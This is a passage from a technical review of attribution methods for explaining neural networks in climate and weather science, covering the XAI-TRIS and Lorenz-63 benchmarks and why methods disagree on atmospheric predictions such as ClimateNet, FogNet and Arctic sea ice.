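Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) built the image benchmark XAI-TRIS to test methods against the association standard. In an earlier linear benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), SHAP and LRP had also failed to reject suppressors. Each XAI-TRIS dataset has 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels, containing T-shaped or L-shaped blocks like those in Tetris. The benchmark has four tasks.

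| Task | What the network must recognise |
|---|---|
| Linear | Whether a faint T appears at the top left or an L at the bottom right |
| Multiplicative | The same, but the shape multiplies the background instead of adding to it |
| Moving shapes | Whether the shape is a T or an L, in any position and at any right-angle rotation |
| XOR | Whether a T and an L have the same sign (both bright or both dark) or opposite signs |

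The true map marks which pixels belong to the shapes but doesn't give the sign or size of each pixel's contribution, so it is much less detailed than the true contributions in the temperature benchmark. One score is the share of an attribution map's total attribution, ignoring signs, that falls on these pixels. In the tasks with fixed positions, the two shapes cover about an eighth of the image, so a map that highlighted every pixel equally would score roughly 0.125.

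The backgrounds are pure noise, smoothed noise or photographs. Smoothing creates suppressors, because it gives a pixel just outside the shape nearly the same noise as a pixel inside it. A network can then subtract one from the other, and the accuracy figures suggest that the networks did so. On the linear task, they classified 88–90% of images correctly with pure noise and about 100% with smoothed noise, even though the team had made the shapes fainter in the smoothed noise.

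Clark and colleagues tested sixteen attribution methods on a linear model, a fully connected network and a convolutional network. No method was best overall. In most cases the attribution maps scored lower on smoothed backgrounds than on pure noise. With smoothed backgrounds, a simple edge detector beat nearly all the methods on the moving shapes and XOR tasks. The team warns that the shapes stood out unusually clearly, which makes that task less realistic. Networks with similar accuracy could produce very different maps.

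The methods may have represented the networks faithfully despite these low scores. If a network subtracts the noise in a background pixel, a faithful map has to highlight that pixel, and the benchmark counts this as an error. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) makes this general criticism of tabular-data benchmarks that define the truth independently of the model. *XAI-Units* (2025) avoids the problem by using handcrafted models whose behaviour is known in advance.

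The XOR task shows a weakness in the association standard. The T is bright in half of the images of each class and dark in the other half, so none of its pixels is individually associated with the class. If we applied the standard strictly to single pixels, the correct map would be blank. The benchmark still counts the shapes as important because the researchers built the classes from them.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, acknowledge this limit with a product like the one at the start of this section. If x₁ and x₂ are each +1 or −1 at random, neither alone gives any information about x₁·x₂, but together they determine it. They propose a version of Shapley values that credits such joint effects but not suppressors. In their example, both diabetes and a large breakfast raise blood glucose. Among patients with the same high reading, those who ate more are less likely to have diabetes,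 so conditional Shapley values make breakfast look protective. The new version treats the glucose level as if someone had set it from outside, which breaks its link with breakfast, so breakfast gets zero. The calculation requires a causal diagram, and producing one for the global ocean would itself be a research result.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) instead extends the pattern method to single predictions. In one example, the target is the product of two signals, s₁ and s₂, and the inputs contain noise d, with x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d. The best model recovers s₁·s₂ by computing (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). If s₁ = 2, s₂ = 3 and d = 1, the inputs are (3, 2, 1) and the output is 6. Integrated gradients and Shapley values with a zero baseline both give (4.5, 2, −0.5), so x₃ gets a nonzero attribution even though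 it contains only noise.

Gjølbye and colleagues' method, PatternLocal, approximates the model near this input with a linear one, whose slopes here are (3, 2, −1). It then measures how each input varies with the linear model's output in similar training samples. One more unit of noise raises x₁ and x₃ by 1 and lowers x₂ by 1, which changes the output by 3 − 2 − 1 = 0, so x₃ gets no attribution. They report that PatternLocal consistently beat other methods on XAI-TRIS. It needs enough training samples that resemble the one it explains, and about 2,000 months of observations may not provide them.

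### Auditing a network or learning about the climate

Interventional values are usually the right standard for auditing a forecasting network. If the haze instrument fails and reports zero, the prediction in the example jumps from 1 to 3, and the attribution of −2 warns an operator that the prediction depends on the haze reading. A method that assigned the reading an attribution of zero would hide this dependence. Haufe and colleagues point out that such an audit is incomplete, because a large attribution doesn't show whether the network uses an input as evidence or only to remove noise from another input.

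Association with the target is a better starting point for learning about the climate. A scientist who wants to know which oceans are linked to a region's rainfall doesn't want a map that highlights a patch of water only because it helps cancel noise elsewhere. But association doesn't establish causation, because El Niño can warm the Indian Ocean and change rainfall in another region, so the Indian Ocean's temperature and that rainfall may be associated even if neither affects the other. Haufe and colleagues therefore call their property necessary but not sufficient. A scientist can also check whether each cell is associated with rainfall without using a neural network. A network is therefore most useful for finding joint effects, which single-cell associations can miss.

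Comparing the two kinds of map therefore makes sense. If a cell has a large interventional attribution but no association with the observed rainfall, it may be a suppressor or act jointly with another cell. Adding up the attributions of related cells can also help, as it did when networks divided credit differently among neighbours. In the haze example, 3 and −2 add up to the signal of 1, and any complete split of the product adds up to 6. The total is only useful if the scientist has grouped the right cells, which may be hard because a suppressor could be far from the cells it is related to.

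## Testing against known equations in the Lorenz system

When inputs interact, the true contribution of each can be defined in several ways. Higgs and colleagues used three definitions rather than choosing one. They derived a separate reference for each family of attribution methods from the Lorenz system, a small chaotic system whose equations are known exactly. They could also check whether a network that forecasts the system well has learned the right slopes.

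### A forecast with three inputs

In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz reduced the motion of a fluid heated from below to three equations, now known as the Lorenz-63 system:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Here x is the strength of the circulation, and y and z describe how the temperature varies horizontally and vertically. The products xz and xy make the inputs interact, so the system, unlike the temperature benchmark, isn't a sum of separate terms.

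Over time, the state traces a shape like a butterfly. It loops around one wing, or lobe, then crosses to the other at irregular intervals. Two slightly different starting states on a lobe usually stay close together during a short forecast. Near the crossing, where x and y are close to zero, a small change in either can decide which lobe the state goes to next.

Higgs and colleagues trained a network to take the system's three current values and forecast them 0.25 time units ahead, roughly a third of a loop. The network has three hidden layers of 128, 64 and 64 ReLU units. The data came from one simulation of 200,000 steps, and the team used 64% of it for training. On the held-out test data, the network reached an R² of 0.9999, compared with about 0.99 for the network in the temperature benchmark.

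Since there are three inputs and three outputs, an attribution "map" here is a table of nine numbers, one for each pair.

### The exact derivative of a forecast

All three references start from the tangent-linear model, which gives the exact derivative of the physical forecast. It follows a tiny displacement (a, b, c) from the state (x, y, z) as both move forward in time:

da/dt = 10(b − a)

db/dt = (28 − z)a − b − xc

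dc/dt = ya + xb − (8/3)c

We get these equations by differentiating Lorenz's. They are linear in a, b and c, but their coefficients change with the state. Running them for 0.25 time units from a displacement of 1 in x alone gives the slope of each forecast value with respect to the initial x. Two more runs, for y and z, complete the table of nine slopes.

The calculation is easy at the origin because a state of (0, 0, 0) never moves, so the coefficients stay constant. After 0.25 time units, a displacement of 0.01 in y grows to about 0.12 in y and 0.06 in x, while a displacement of 0.01 in z shrinks to about 0.005. The origin lies off the butterfly, but displacements from states near the crossing grow rapidly in a similar way.

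Weather forecasters often run this calculation backwards, using an adjoint model. One backward run gives the slopes of a single output with respect to every input, just as a backward pass does for a neural network, so a saliency map is the network's version of the same calculation. *What Is an Adjoint Model?* describes sensitivity analysis as the main application of adjoint models.

### A reference for each family

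Higgs and colleagues put the physical slopes into the formulas of three attribution methods.

| Reference | Formula for input i | Methods it is meant for |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative | slope | Saliency |
| State-weighted derivative | input × slope | Input×Gradient, LRP |
| Path-integrated derivative | (input − baseline) × average slope on the way from the baseline | Integrated gradients, SHAP |

To see how the references differ, consider a much shorter forecast of z, a single simple step of 0.01 time units:

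next z = z + 0.01(xy − 8z/3)

If x = 5, y = 8 and z = 20, the next z is 19.87. With a baseline of zero, the three references are as follows.

| Reference | x | y | z | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.97 | not meaningful |
| State-weighted derivative | 0.40 | 0.40 | 19.47 | 20.27 |
| Path-integrated derivative | 0.20 | 0.20 | 19.47 | 19.87 |

As in the earlier product example, the state-weighted version counts xy twice, so its total is 0.40 too high, while the path-integrated version splits xy equally between x and y. The actual experiment used the system's mean state as the baseline for integrated gradients and SHAP.

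In this design, the reference for Input×Gradient is Input×Gradient applied to the true forecast instead of the network's, so any mismatch must come from the network's slopes rather than the method. The same is true of saliency and, apart from the finite number of steps, of integrated gradients. LRP and SHAP use different formulas from their references, which can also cause mismatches. A high score against the matching reference therefore shows that the network has learned the right slopes, but not that scientists should prefer that family's definition of a contribution.

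### Three groups of methods

The team tested seven methods: saliency, Input×Gradient, three LRP rules, integrated gradients and exact Shapley values. Exact Shapley values were practical to compute because three inputs have only eight subsets. For each method, the team computed the nine numbers at 500 states on the Lorenz attractor, which gave a list of 4,500 numbers. They then correlated the methods' lists with each other and with the three references.

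The results fell into three groups, each containing one reference and the methods it was meant for. In the second group, Input×Gradient had a correlation of 0.95 with the LRP rules ε and γ, but only 0.68 with LRP-α1β0. With signs ignored, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.50. Higgs and colleagues used the α1β0 rule in only one layer of the network and the ε rule in the others, so using α1β0 throughout would probably have made a larger difference.

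The correlations between saliency and the second group were close to zero, ranging from −0.08 to 0.02. This is partly because Lorenz's equations stay the same if x and y both change sign, so every state has a mirror image on the other lobe of the butterfly. The slope of the forecast x with respect to the current x is the same in both states, but multiplying it by x gives opposite signs. Six of the nine pairs cancel in this way. A similar symmetry kept saliency's score close to zero on the temperature data.

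The groups also highlight different parts of the butterfly. Saliency gives x and y the most importance near the crossing, where small changes matter most. Input×Gradient gives them little importance there because both are close to zero. The saliency map would be more useful to a forecaster who wanted to know where better measurements would help most, since the Input×Gradient map would point them away from the crossing.

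### Four ways to score a match

Higgs and colleagues scored each method against each reference in four ways. Suppose the reference values for one output are (3, −2, 0.5) and a method returns (1.5, −2.5, 0.2).

| Score | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sign agreement | Share of values with the correct sign, leaving out the smallest quarter of the reference values | 1 |
| Dominant-variable accuracy | How often the method and the reference agree on the largest input, ignoring signs | 0 |
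| Rank correlation | Whether the inputs are in the right order of size, averaged over states and outputs | 0.5 |
| Magnitude correlation | Pearson correlation between the sizes, calculated over all states, outputs and inputs together | 0.65 |

The example gets every sign right but ranks the wrong input first. Two of the scores are coarse because there are only three inputs. Random guessing would identify the dominant input a third of the time, and the rank correlation for one output can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1 unless there are ties. The magnitude correlation is more demanding because it pools all the states, so a method must also give larger values at the states where the reference values are larger.

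Magnitude correlation separated the families most clearly. Except for LRP-α1β0, methods had correlations of 0.86–0.99 with their own family's reference and 0.19–0.33 with another family's. Sign agreement differed less, at 0.90–1.00 for matching references and 0.65–0.76 for mismatched ones.

Higgs and colleagues attribute the high sign agreement to the Lorenz equations, which fix the sign of each slope for all three references. This can't be the full explanation, because multiplying a slope by a negative x reverses its sign. Random signs would also agree about half the time, so 0.65 is only modestly better than chance.

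Summing attributions over the outputs can also hide which output an input affects most. When the team summed the absolute values of each input's attributions over the three outputs, integrated gradients and SHAP both ranked y first. The full tables showed that y mattered largely through its effect on the forecast of z.

### Worse maps where the forecasts are better

The team then examined where on the butterfly the maps matched the physics. For each state, they treated the nine values of the map and of the reference as two lists, a and t, and calculated

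error = 1 − Σaᵢtᵢ / √(Σaᵢ² · Σtᵢ²)

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is a correlation computed without subtracting the averages. The error is 0 if the lists are proportional and 1 if they are orthogonal.

They compared this error with how strongly the forecast stretches small differences. Over 0.25 time units, a tiny ball of starting states around the current one becomes an ellipsoid. The anisotropy of the derivative is the length of the ellipsoid's longest axis divided by the length of its shortest, and it is high near the crossing.

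For six of the seven methods, the error against the matching reference fell as anisotropy rose, with rank correlations between −0.46 and −0.80. But the network's forecast error rose with anisotropy (rank correlation 0.23). Higgs and colleagues conclude that the maps agree least with the physics on the stable lobes, where the network forecasts best.

They argue that forecast errors near the crossing are unavoidable because the system itself amplifies them. If the network's slopes are correct there, it has learned the local dynamics. On the lobes, small errors don't grow much, so a network can have the wrong slopes and still forecast well.

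A forecast can be accurate even when its slopes are wrong. If we add 0.01·sin(100x) to a perfect forecast, the forecast changes by at most 0.01, but its slope with respect to x changes by up to 1. Training that only penalises forecast errors would barely penalise this change, but a saliency map could be completely wrong as a result.

### How strong is the link with forecast error?

The correlation of 0.23 is weak. Its square shows that anisotropy accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the ranking of forecast errors. The p-value is tiny, around 10⁻³⁸, because the team used 3,000 states. With that many states, even a link this weak is unlikely to be a coincidence.

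Higgs and colleagues also don't report a direct correlation between map error and forecast error. They correlate each with anisotropy, which doesn't establish how the two errors are related. In the strongest result, map error has a correlation of −0.80 with anisotropy. If forecast error has a correlation of 0.23 with anisotropy, the correlation between the two errors could still be anything from −0.77 to 0.40. For the weakest result, −0.46, the range is even wider.

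The evidence supports the narrower claim that low forecast error on the lobes doesn't guarantee correct slopes there. It also counts against the simple explanation that the maps are better near the crossing because the network forecasts better there. But "worst where it forecasts best" suggests a much tighter relationship than the numbers show.

### Is a stretched derivative easier to match?

Part of the pattern may come from the error measure, because a mistake of a given size lowers cosine similarity less when the true slopes are large. Suppose the network's slopes differ from the true ones by an error of size 1, at right angles to the true slopes, where size means the square root of the sum of the nine squared values. The cosine error is then 0.29 if the true slopes have size 1, but only 0.005 if they have size 10.

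High anisotropy goes with large slopes in this system. Kang, Nguyen and Bui-Thanh (2026) note in *Second-order consistency for learning chaotic dynamics via randomized Jacobian matching* that the Lorenz equations shrink volumes at the same rate everywhere, 13.67 per time unit. Over 0.25 time units, every tiny ball therefore becomes an ellipsoid with e^(−3.42), or about 3.3%, of its original volume. Because this volume is fixed, the ellipsoid can be highly anisotropic only if its longest axis has grown enough. That axis must have grown by a factor of at least 3.2 for an anisotropy of 1,000, and at least 6.4 for 8,000.

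A network whose slopes were equally inaccurate everywhere would thus tend to produce the pattern that Higgs and colleagues found. They didn't report whether the absolute error of the slopes is larger on the lobes, which would help show whether uniform inaccuracy explains the pattern.

The mismatched maps from Input×Gradient and integrated gradients did not come closer to the plain derivative near the crossing; their errors were flat or rose slightly with anisotropy. This rules out a cruder version of the objection, that any map can easily match a strongly stretched derivative. But these maps measure a different quantity and aren't the true slopes plus a small error, so larger slopes wouldn't help them in the same way.

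Networks may also learn the stretching more easily than the shrinking. *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?* (Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy, 2024) tests networks using Lyapunov exponents, the average rates at which small differences grow or shrink. The Lorenz system has exponents of about 0.9, 0 and −14.5. A network trained only on forecasts had an average error below 5% and got the positive exponent about right but the negative one wrong. Adding the true slopes to the training objective reduced the combined error over the three exponents from 9.7 to 0.01.

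One likely reason is that the butterfly-shaped attractor is almost as thin as a sheet. The training data contain hardly any states displaced off the sheet, so they provide little information about how such displacements evolve. Similarly, the data couldn't determine how to divide the credit between neighbouring ocean cells.

The stretched direction dominates the cosine score near the crossing, so a network could score well there by learning how differences grow, even if its slopes in the shrinking direction were wrong. Higgs and colleagues rightly treat a good match as evidence of learned dynamics, but it is mainly evidence about the stretching.

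### The same gap in other networks

Other experiments also suggest that accurate forecasts don't guarantee accurate slopes. Kang and colleagues trained a network on single Lorenz steps of 0.01 time units. Its average squared error for one step was about 0.001, but when they fed its forecasts back in repeatedly, x and y reached values of around 1,000, whereas on the real attractor they stay within about 30 of zero. The distance between two nearby states grows by less than 1% on average in one such step, so the training data hardly constrain the slopes. Over the 0.25 time units that Higgs and colleagues used, it grows by about 25% on average, which should constrain them better.

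Noise makes the problem worse. In *Watch your neighbors*, Ko, Giraldo and Lee (2026) trained networks on Lorenz data with 10% noise. With ordinary training, a network learned the system's direction and speed of motion moderately well over most of the butterfly, but its slopes were "completely erroneous". They improved the slopes by also training the network to reproduce how groups of neighbouring states spread out over time. Unlike Park and colleagues' remedy, this doesn't require the true slopes.

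*Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test, using the kind of heated fluid that Lorenz simplified. The researchers simulated the fluid on a grid of 128 by 64 points, with a temperature and two velocities at each point. They trained four types of network on the same 50 simulations and tested them on another 20. For each network, they then calculated how the average temperature in a target region, 20 forecast steps ahead, depended on earlier states, and compared these slopes with those from an adjoint model of the same equations.

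| Network, from best to worst forecast | Cosine similarity with the true slopes | Relative error of the slopes |
|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.3 | about 2 |
| AFNO | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| FNO | 0.3 | about 2 |

All four networks forecast well, with errors below about 12% even after 100 steps. The relative error of the slopes is the size of the mistake divided by the size of the true slopes, so a map of all zeros would score exactly 1. Three of the networks, including the second-best forecaster, scored worse than 1 on average.

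Chen and colleagues also checked that each network's slopes correctly predicted how its forecasts would respond to small changes in the input. The saliency maps were therefore faithful to the networks, which had learned the wrong slopes. These errors matter for forecasting. When the team started each network from many slightly different states, networks with worse slopes were also worse at predicting how the differences would affect the target region.

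However, the network with the best forecasts also had the best slopes, so better forecasts don't generally come with worse slopes, at least across networks. This doesn't conflict with the result from Higgs and colleagues, who compared different states within a single network.

### Three variables and exact equations

Higgs and colleagues call the Lorenz system "a best case". Its equations are exact, its data contain no noise, and a scientist can inspect all nine slopes at every point on its butterfly-shaped attractor. Nobody has exact equations from which to derive a reference for a weather model with millions of inputs. *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation* (Tian, Holdaway and Kleist, 2024) compared the derivatives of AI weather models with those of a physics-based model, which is itself an approximation of the atmosphere.

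The path-integrated reference also includes unrealistic states between the baseline and the input. The Lorenz equations still give valid slopes there, but the network was not trained on such states. Some of the mismatch for integrated gradients may therefore reflect the network's behaviour on states that would never be used to make a forecast.

The experiment also used only one network and one forecast length. Krell and colleagues found that networks with different random starting weights can learn different functions from the same data, so another Lorenz network could have accurate slopes in different places. Repeating the test with ten networks would take little computation in a system this small and would show whether the poor slopes on the lobes are typical or specific to one training run.

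## How far methods disagree on the same atmospheric prediction

Networks trained on real or simulated weather have no reference like the Lorenz equations, so researchers can only compare the methods' maps with each other. If two methods measure the same quantity and their maps differ, at least one map is wrong, but maps that agree may also both be wrong.

### Counting atmospheric rivers

Mamalakis and colleagues compared twelve methods on a single prediction from ClimateNet, a public dataset of simulated weather. For 456 simulated days, experts had marked the atmospheric rivers and tropical cyclones on a world map. The group trained a convolutional network to classify a map as having zero, one, or at least two atmospheric rivers. The network's inputs were the west–east and south–north winds in the lower atmosphere, and the total water vapour above each point.

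Since 456 days are too few to train a deep network, the group cut each world map into six pieces, using 2,370 pieces for training and 366 for testing. Each piece has three fields of 192 by 192 pixels, or 110,592 input values, about 47 times the number of training samples. The network classified 62% of the test pieces correctly. Random guessing would get 33% if the three classes were equally common.

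The group compared how the methods explained the network's answer for a piece in which the experts had marked two rivers. The network had correctly answered "two or more".

| Method | Map for the west–east wind |
|---|---|
| Saliency, SmoothGrad, Input×Gradient, integrated gradients, LRP-z | Noise with no readable pattern |
| LRP-α1β0, Deep Taylor | Positive values only, highest on the winds along the two rivers |
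| Composite LRP, Deep SHAP | The same two wind patterns, more clearly |
| Composite LRP with flat rule | Two areas close to the marked rivers, for all three fields together |
| PatternAttribution | Mainly one of the two rivers |
| PatternNet | Every area with wind from the west |

A scientist could conclude that the network relied on both rivers, one river, westerly winds in general, or nothing recognisable, depending on which map they saw.

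However, the twelve maps are not all independent. LRP-z duplicates Input×Gradient, and Deep Taylor nearly duplicates LRP-α1β0, so a majority vote would give these results extra weight.

Mamalakis and colleagues attribute the noise to gradient shattering, because this network is almost twice as deep as the one for circular and square frames. But it also had far less training data, with 2,370 samples compared with 450,000 images for the frames network. A network trained on so few samples may really have slopes that change erratically from pixel to pixel, and in that case a noisy map would be accurate. Training the same design on far more samples would help separate the two explanations, since noise that persisted would suggest that depth was the cause.

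Deep SHAP is also hard to fit into the group's account. The study's summary table lists it as vulnerable to gradient shattering, and on the frames its maps were about as noisy as those from integrated gradients. But on the deeper ClimateNet network it gave one of the clearest maps. Averaging over many baselines may have smoothed that map, but the study didn't test this.

The colour scale may exaggerate some of the differences. It depends on each map's largest value, so a single extreme pixel could make the rest of a map look pale.

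### What the experts' labels can and can't settle

The experts' labels can't determine which attribution map is correct, because they mark where the rivers are, not what the network used. Mamalakis and colleagues point out that the network may have relied on information outside the rivers, such as the winds around a nearby storm. A map that highlighted the storm would then be correct, even though it didn't match the labels.

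The group nevertheless concluded from the flat-rule map that the network had based its answer on the winds along the labelled rivers, and suggested that this might make the network more trustworthy. That conclusion assumes that the map is faithful, which the labels can't establish. Some of the composite LRP map's resemblance to the rivers could also have appeared even if they had little effect on the score, because atmospheric rivers have strong winds and the rule that composite LRP applies in the convolutional layers gives larger shares to larger inputs.

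The group also used each method to explain why the network had given a low probability to "no rivers". The readable maps showed roughly the same patterns with the opposite sign. This fits with the network having detected the two rivers and used them as evidence against that class. But it is weak evidence that the maps are right, because the scores for "two or more" and "none" should respond in opposite ways to almost anything the network has learned about rivers.

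The network's low accuracy adds another uncertainty. Suppose the three classes are equally common, and the network recognises the right answer in 43% of cases and guesses in the rest. Its accuracy would then be 62%, and about three in ten of its correct answers would be lucky guesses. The network can therefore be correct without having found the rivers, and a faithful map of a lucky guess might well look like noise.

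This one prediction shows that popular attribution methods can disagree completely on atmospheric data, but not how often they do or which of the maps was right.

### Fog forecasts and the size of the pieces

Explanations can also conflict when the method stays the same. The study *Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models* examines FogNet, a convolutional network that predicts a day ahead whether visibility at an airport in Port Aransas, Texas, will fall below 6,400 metres. FogNet's input is 384 small maps, called channels, each 32 by 32 cells. Most channels show one weather variable at a particular height and time. The channels form five groups of physically related variables, such as the wind at different heights.

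The researchers used permutation importance, which shuffles one input's values among the test cases, giving each forecast that input from a different day, and measures how much the network's skill falls. It ranks the inputs by their average importance across all 2,229 test cases, so it doesn't explain any single forecast.

The researchers shuffled inputs at three scales: whole groups, single channels, and superpixels within a channel. For channels and superpixels, they summed the results to get a total for each group. The group that includes surface moisture, visibility and vertical air motion was the most important of the five by either sum, but the least important when they shuffled whole groups. The group with temperature and relative humidity at different heights had almost no importance at the superpixel scale but substantial importance when shuffled as a whole.

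One explanation is that fog often forms under a temperature inversion, in which the air gets warmer with height. Detecting an inversion requires temperatures from more than one height, so shuffling a single channel has little effect, while shuffling all the heights together destroys the pattern.

Redundant channels have a similar effect. Suppose a network predicts the average of n identical channels, each with a variance of 1. Shuffling one channel adds an average squared error of 2/n², so the separate results for all n channels add up to 2/n. Shuffling the channels together, in the same order, adds an error of 2. For 20 channels, the separate results total 0.1, while the group result is 2. A single channel carrying the same information would score 2 either way, so it would look 20 times as important as the group when channels are shuffled separately and equally important when the group is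 shuffled together. FogNet's researchers measured skill scores instead of squared error, but shuffling a group's channels separately can lower its measured importance in the same way.

Summing the values for single cells worked well on the synthetic temperature data, but those values were attributions, which divide up the output, while losses of skill are not generally additive.

The researchers argue that each grouping measures something different about the network, and that comparing the results reveals the scale of the patterns it has learned. A group that matters only as a whole probably contains a large-scale pattern. This interpretation makes sense for temperature and humidity, although some of the disagreement had other causes. Three runs of the superpixel calculation, each taking 80 hours, produced maps with little similarity. The totals for each channel were fairly consistent, so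 the method was unstable mainly in where it placed importance within a channel.

Different measures ranked the same five groups differently. Retraining the network without one group at a time made the groups look about equally important, probably because a new network can learn to use the remaining groups in place of the missing information. Permutation can't show this substitution, because the trained network still relies on the information that the shuffling destroyed.

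### Sea ice: agreement on what, disagreement on where

Hoffman, Mazloff and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Trustworthiness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, studied a network that predicts the daily motion of Arctic sea ice. Its inputs are that day's wind and the previous day's ice motion and ice concentration (the fraction of the sea surface that ice covers). Its predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with observed ice motion.

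They compared three measures of how much each input mattered across the Arctic. The first was a form of composite LRP, averaged over predictions for 219 locations and over all the days. The second was permutation importance. The third was the share of variance each input explained in separate linear regressions, which predicted ice motion almost as well as the neural network.

All three ranked the wind first on average, followed by the previous day's ice motion and then ice concentration. This agrees with older research, in which local wind explained up to 70% of the variation in ice motion over short periods. But the maps of where each input mattered were quite different.

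| Measure | Where wind matters more | Where the previous day's ice motion matters more |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Central Arctic | Central Arctic |
| Permutation importance | Coasts and outlying seas | Coasts |
| LRP | Fairly even, slightly higher along some coasts | Central Arctic |

LRP gave the previous day's ice motion a higher value than the wind at most locations, but the wind had the higher average. This is probably because the average includes land, where wind is the only nonzero input.

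The permutation and LRP maps conflict less than they seem to, because a location means something different in each. A high value on the coast in the permutation map means forecasts for the coast get worse when the researchers shuffle the wind everywhere. In the LRP map, it means coastal wind contributes to forecasts across the Arctic. The regression map describes a different model, so it could differ from the others even if every method were perfect.

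Hoffman and colleagues also made a closer comparison at 17 locations. They changed an input slightly at each location and recorded how far the effect on the forecasts spread, then used LRP to trace the forecast for that location back to its inputs. The influence faded with distance at a similar rate in both methods. For each input, the two methods' average distances were within one standard deviation of each other, although the methods trace influence in opposite directions.

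### Where several methods pointed to the same regions

Ham, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Anthropogenic fingerprints in daily precipitation revealed by deep learning*, trained a convolutional network to estimate the year's global mean temperature from a map of a single day's precipitation. To find which regions carried the signal of global warming, they set blocks of 7 by 7 grid cells to zero, one at a time, for each day from 1980 to 2020 and recorded how the estimate changed. They then mapped the trend in these changes over the 41 years.

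The trend was strongly positive in several regions, including the northern tropical eastern Pacific, the North Atlantic and the Southern Ocean. The same regions stood out when the team used smaller blocks, SHAP or integrated gradients.

This result is much better than the one on ClimateNet, but the test is also easier. The ClimateNet maps explain one prediction pixel by pixel, while Ham and colleagues compared broad regions in a trend calculated from about 15,000 days. Noise that differs from day to day mostly cancels over so many maps. For example, if two methods' maps shared a pattern with a variance of 1 and each had independent noise with a variance of 9, their correlation for one day would be 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. Averaging each method's maps over 100 days with the same pattern would raise the correlation to 1/(1 + 0.09), or 0.92.

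The network's design may also have helped. Its convolutional layers use a smooth S-shaped function instead of ReLUs, so its slopes don't change abruptly, and the team averaged the predictions of five networks with different starting weights.

Methods can also agree on single predictions. Guillaume-Castel, Li and Sobolowski (2026), in *Explainable AI shows that a neural network learns extratropical cyclones as predictors*, trained a network to forecast heavy rain in western Norway up to six days ahead. They report that integrated gradients and a form of composite LRP gave similar spatial patterns, but the integrated gradients maps were much noisier. Their network has four convolutional layers, half as many as the ClimateNet network, which may be why integrated gradients still produced a recognisable pattern.

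Guillaume-Castel and colleagues chose LRP for the rest of the study because its maps were easier to interpret. For 93% of the same-day predictions, the main area that LRP highlighted lay close to the centre of a storm. They didn't report the same figure for integrated gradients. That figure would show whether the extra noise changes the scientific conclusion or only makes the maps harder to read.

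### No general rate of disagreement

These atmospheric studies mostly use words and pictures to describe how well the maps match. They don't report correlations between two methods' maps of the same prediction, so we can't use them to estimate how much methods typically disagree on weather and climate data.

Other studies compare methods without measuring how much their maps overlap. *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model* (2025) tests several methods on a network that forecasts rain one hour ahead from radar images. Integrated gradients did best in a deletion test, although it gave an unreadable map on ClimateNet. *Finding the right XAI method* (2023) scores methods on properties such as robustness, using a network that predicts the decade from a temperature map. Two methods could have similar scores in either study and still highlight different places.

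Outside atmospheric science, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four benchmarks. The median rank correlations were below 0.5, even between methods that people often treat as interchangeable. We can't assume the same figure holds for weather maps, where neighbouring cells are strongly correlated and networks often have far more inputs.

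Higgs and colleagues calculated pairwise agreement between methods in the Lorenz experiment, but that system has only three inputs. A single average over all pairs would have hidden the gap between the families of methods and depended on which methods were included. For example, adding another LRP rule would raise the average agreement without making any map more accurate.

A useful figure for how far two methods disagree on atmospheric predictions would therefore have to come with the names of the methods, their baselines and the size of the input pieces. It would also have to be based on many predictions, including wrong ones, and several trained networks.

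### Sorting the disagreements by cause

Most disagreements on atmospheric data have one or more of five causes. A scientist can often identify the cause by changing one thing at a time.

| Cause | Example | Comparison that helps isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Different question | Permutation importance and LRP on sea ice | Use two methods that measure the same quantity |
| Different baseline | The 2022 temperature map explained against 1850–1880 and against 2025 | Run one method with both baselines |
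| Different grouping | FogNet's channels and whole groups | Run one method with several groupings |
| Noise | Input×Gradient and composite LRP on ClimateNet | Repeat any random steps, then compare totals for larger blocks |
| Sign loss | LRP-α1β0 and composite LRP on ClimateNet | Compare the maps again without their signs |

Two attribution maps of the same prediction can differ and both be correct if the methods measure different quantities or use different baselines or groupings. *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (2026) gives a small example with the function x₁ − x₂. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the output is 2. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives each input an attribution of 1, while the slopes are 1 and −1. Both results are correct, but their cosine similarity is zero.

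Suppose the inputs were temperature anomalies in two patches of ocean, and the output was high because one patch was warm and the other cold. Warming both by the same amount would leave the prediction unchanged. The attribution map would show both patches in red because each contributed half of the output, so a reader might wrongly conclude that the prediction depends on both being warm. The slopes would show that it depends on the contrast between them.

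Attribution methods can disagree for several reasons at once, even within one piece of software. *GeoXplain* describes a tool that can explain the same forecast from the weather model Aurora with saliency, integrated gradients or RISE. RISE hides parts of one input variable and measures how the forecast changes. For variables given at several heights, such as temperature and wind, saliency produces a separate map for each height, but RISE hides all the heights together and produces a single map. If the saliency and RISE maps differed, the cause could be both what each method measures and how it groups the heights.

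Aurora's input includes the state of the atmosphere at two times. This tool's integrated gradients calculation changes both, but its map shows only the attributions for the later time. The map therefore wouldn't generally sum to the difference between the forecast and the baseline forecast, even if the calculation were perfect. Another program could produce a different map from the same attributions by adding the two times together.

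*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends first checking that both methods explain the same output number and divide the input into the same pieces, then comparing how they treat missing inputs. According to the paper, a disagreement is informative only if the methods also share a baseline, a path from the baseline to the input, and a way of altering the inputs. This standard is strict, because two exact methods that met it would differ little, and any remaining difference would come mainly from approximations or programming errors.

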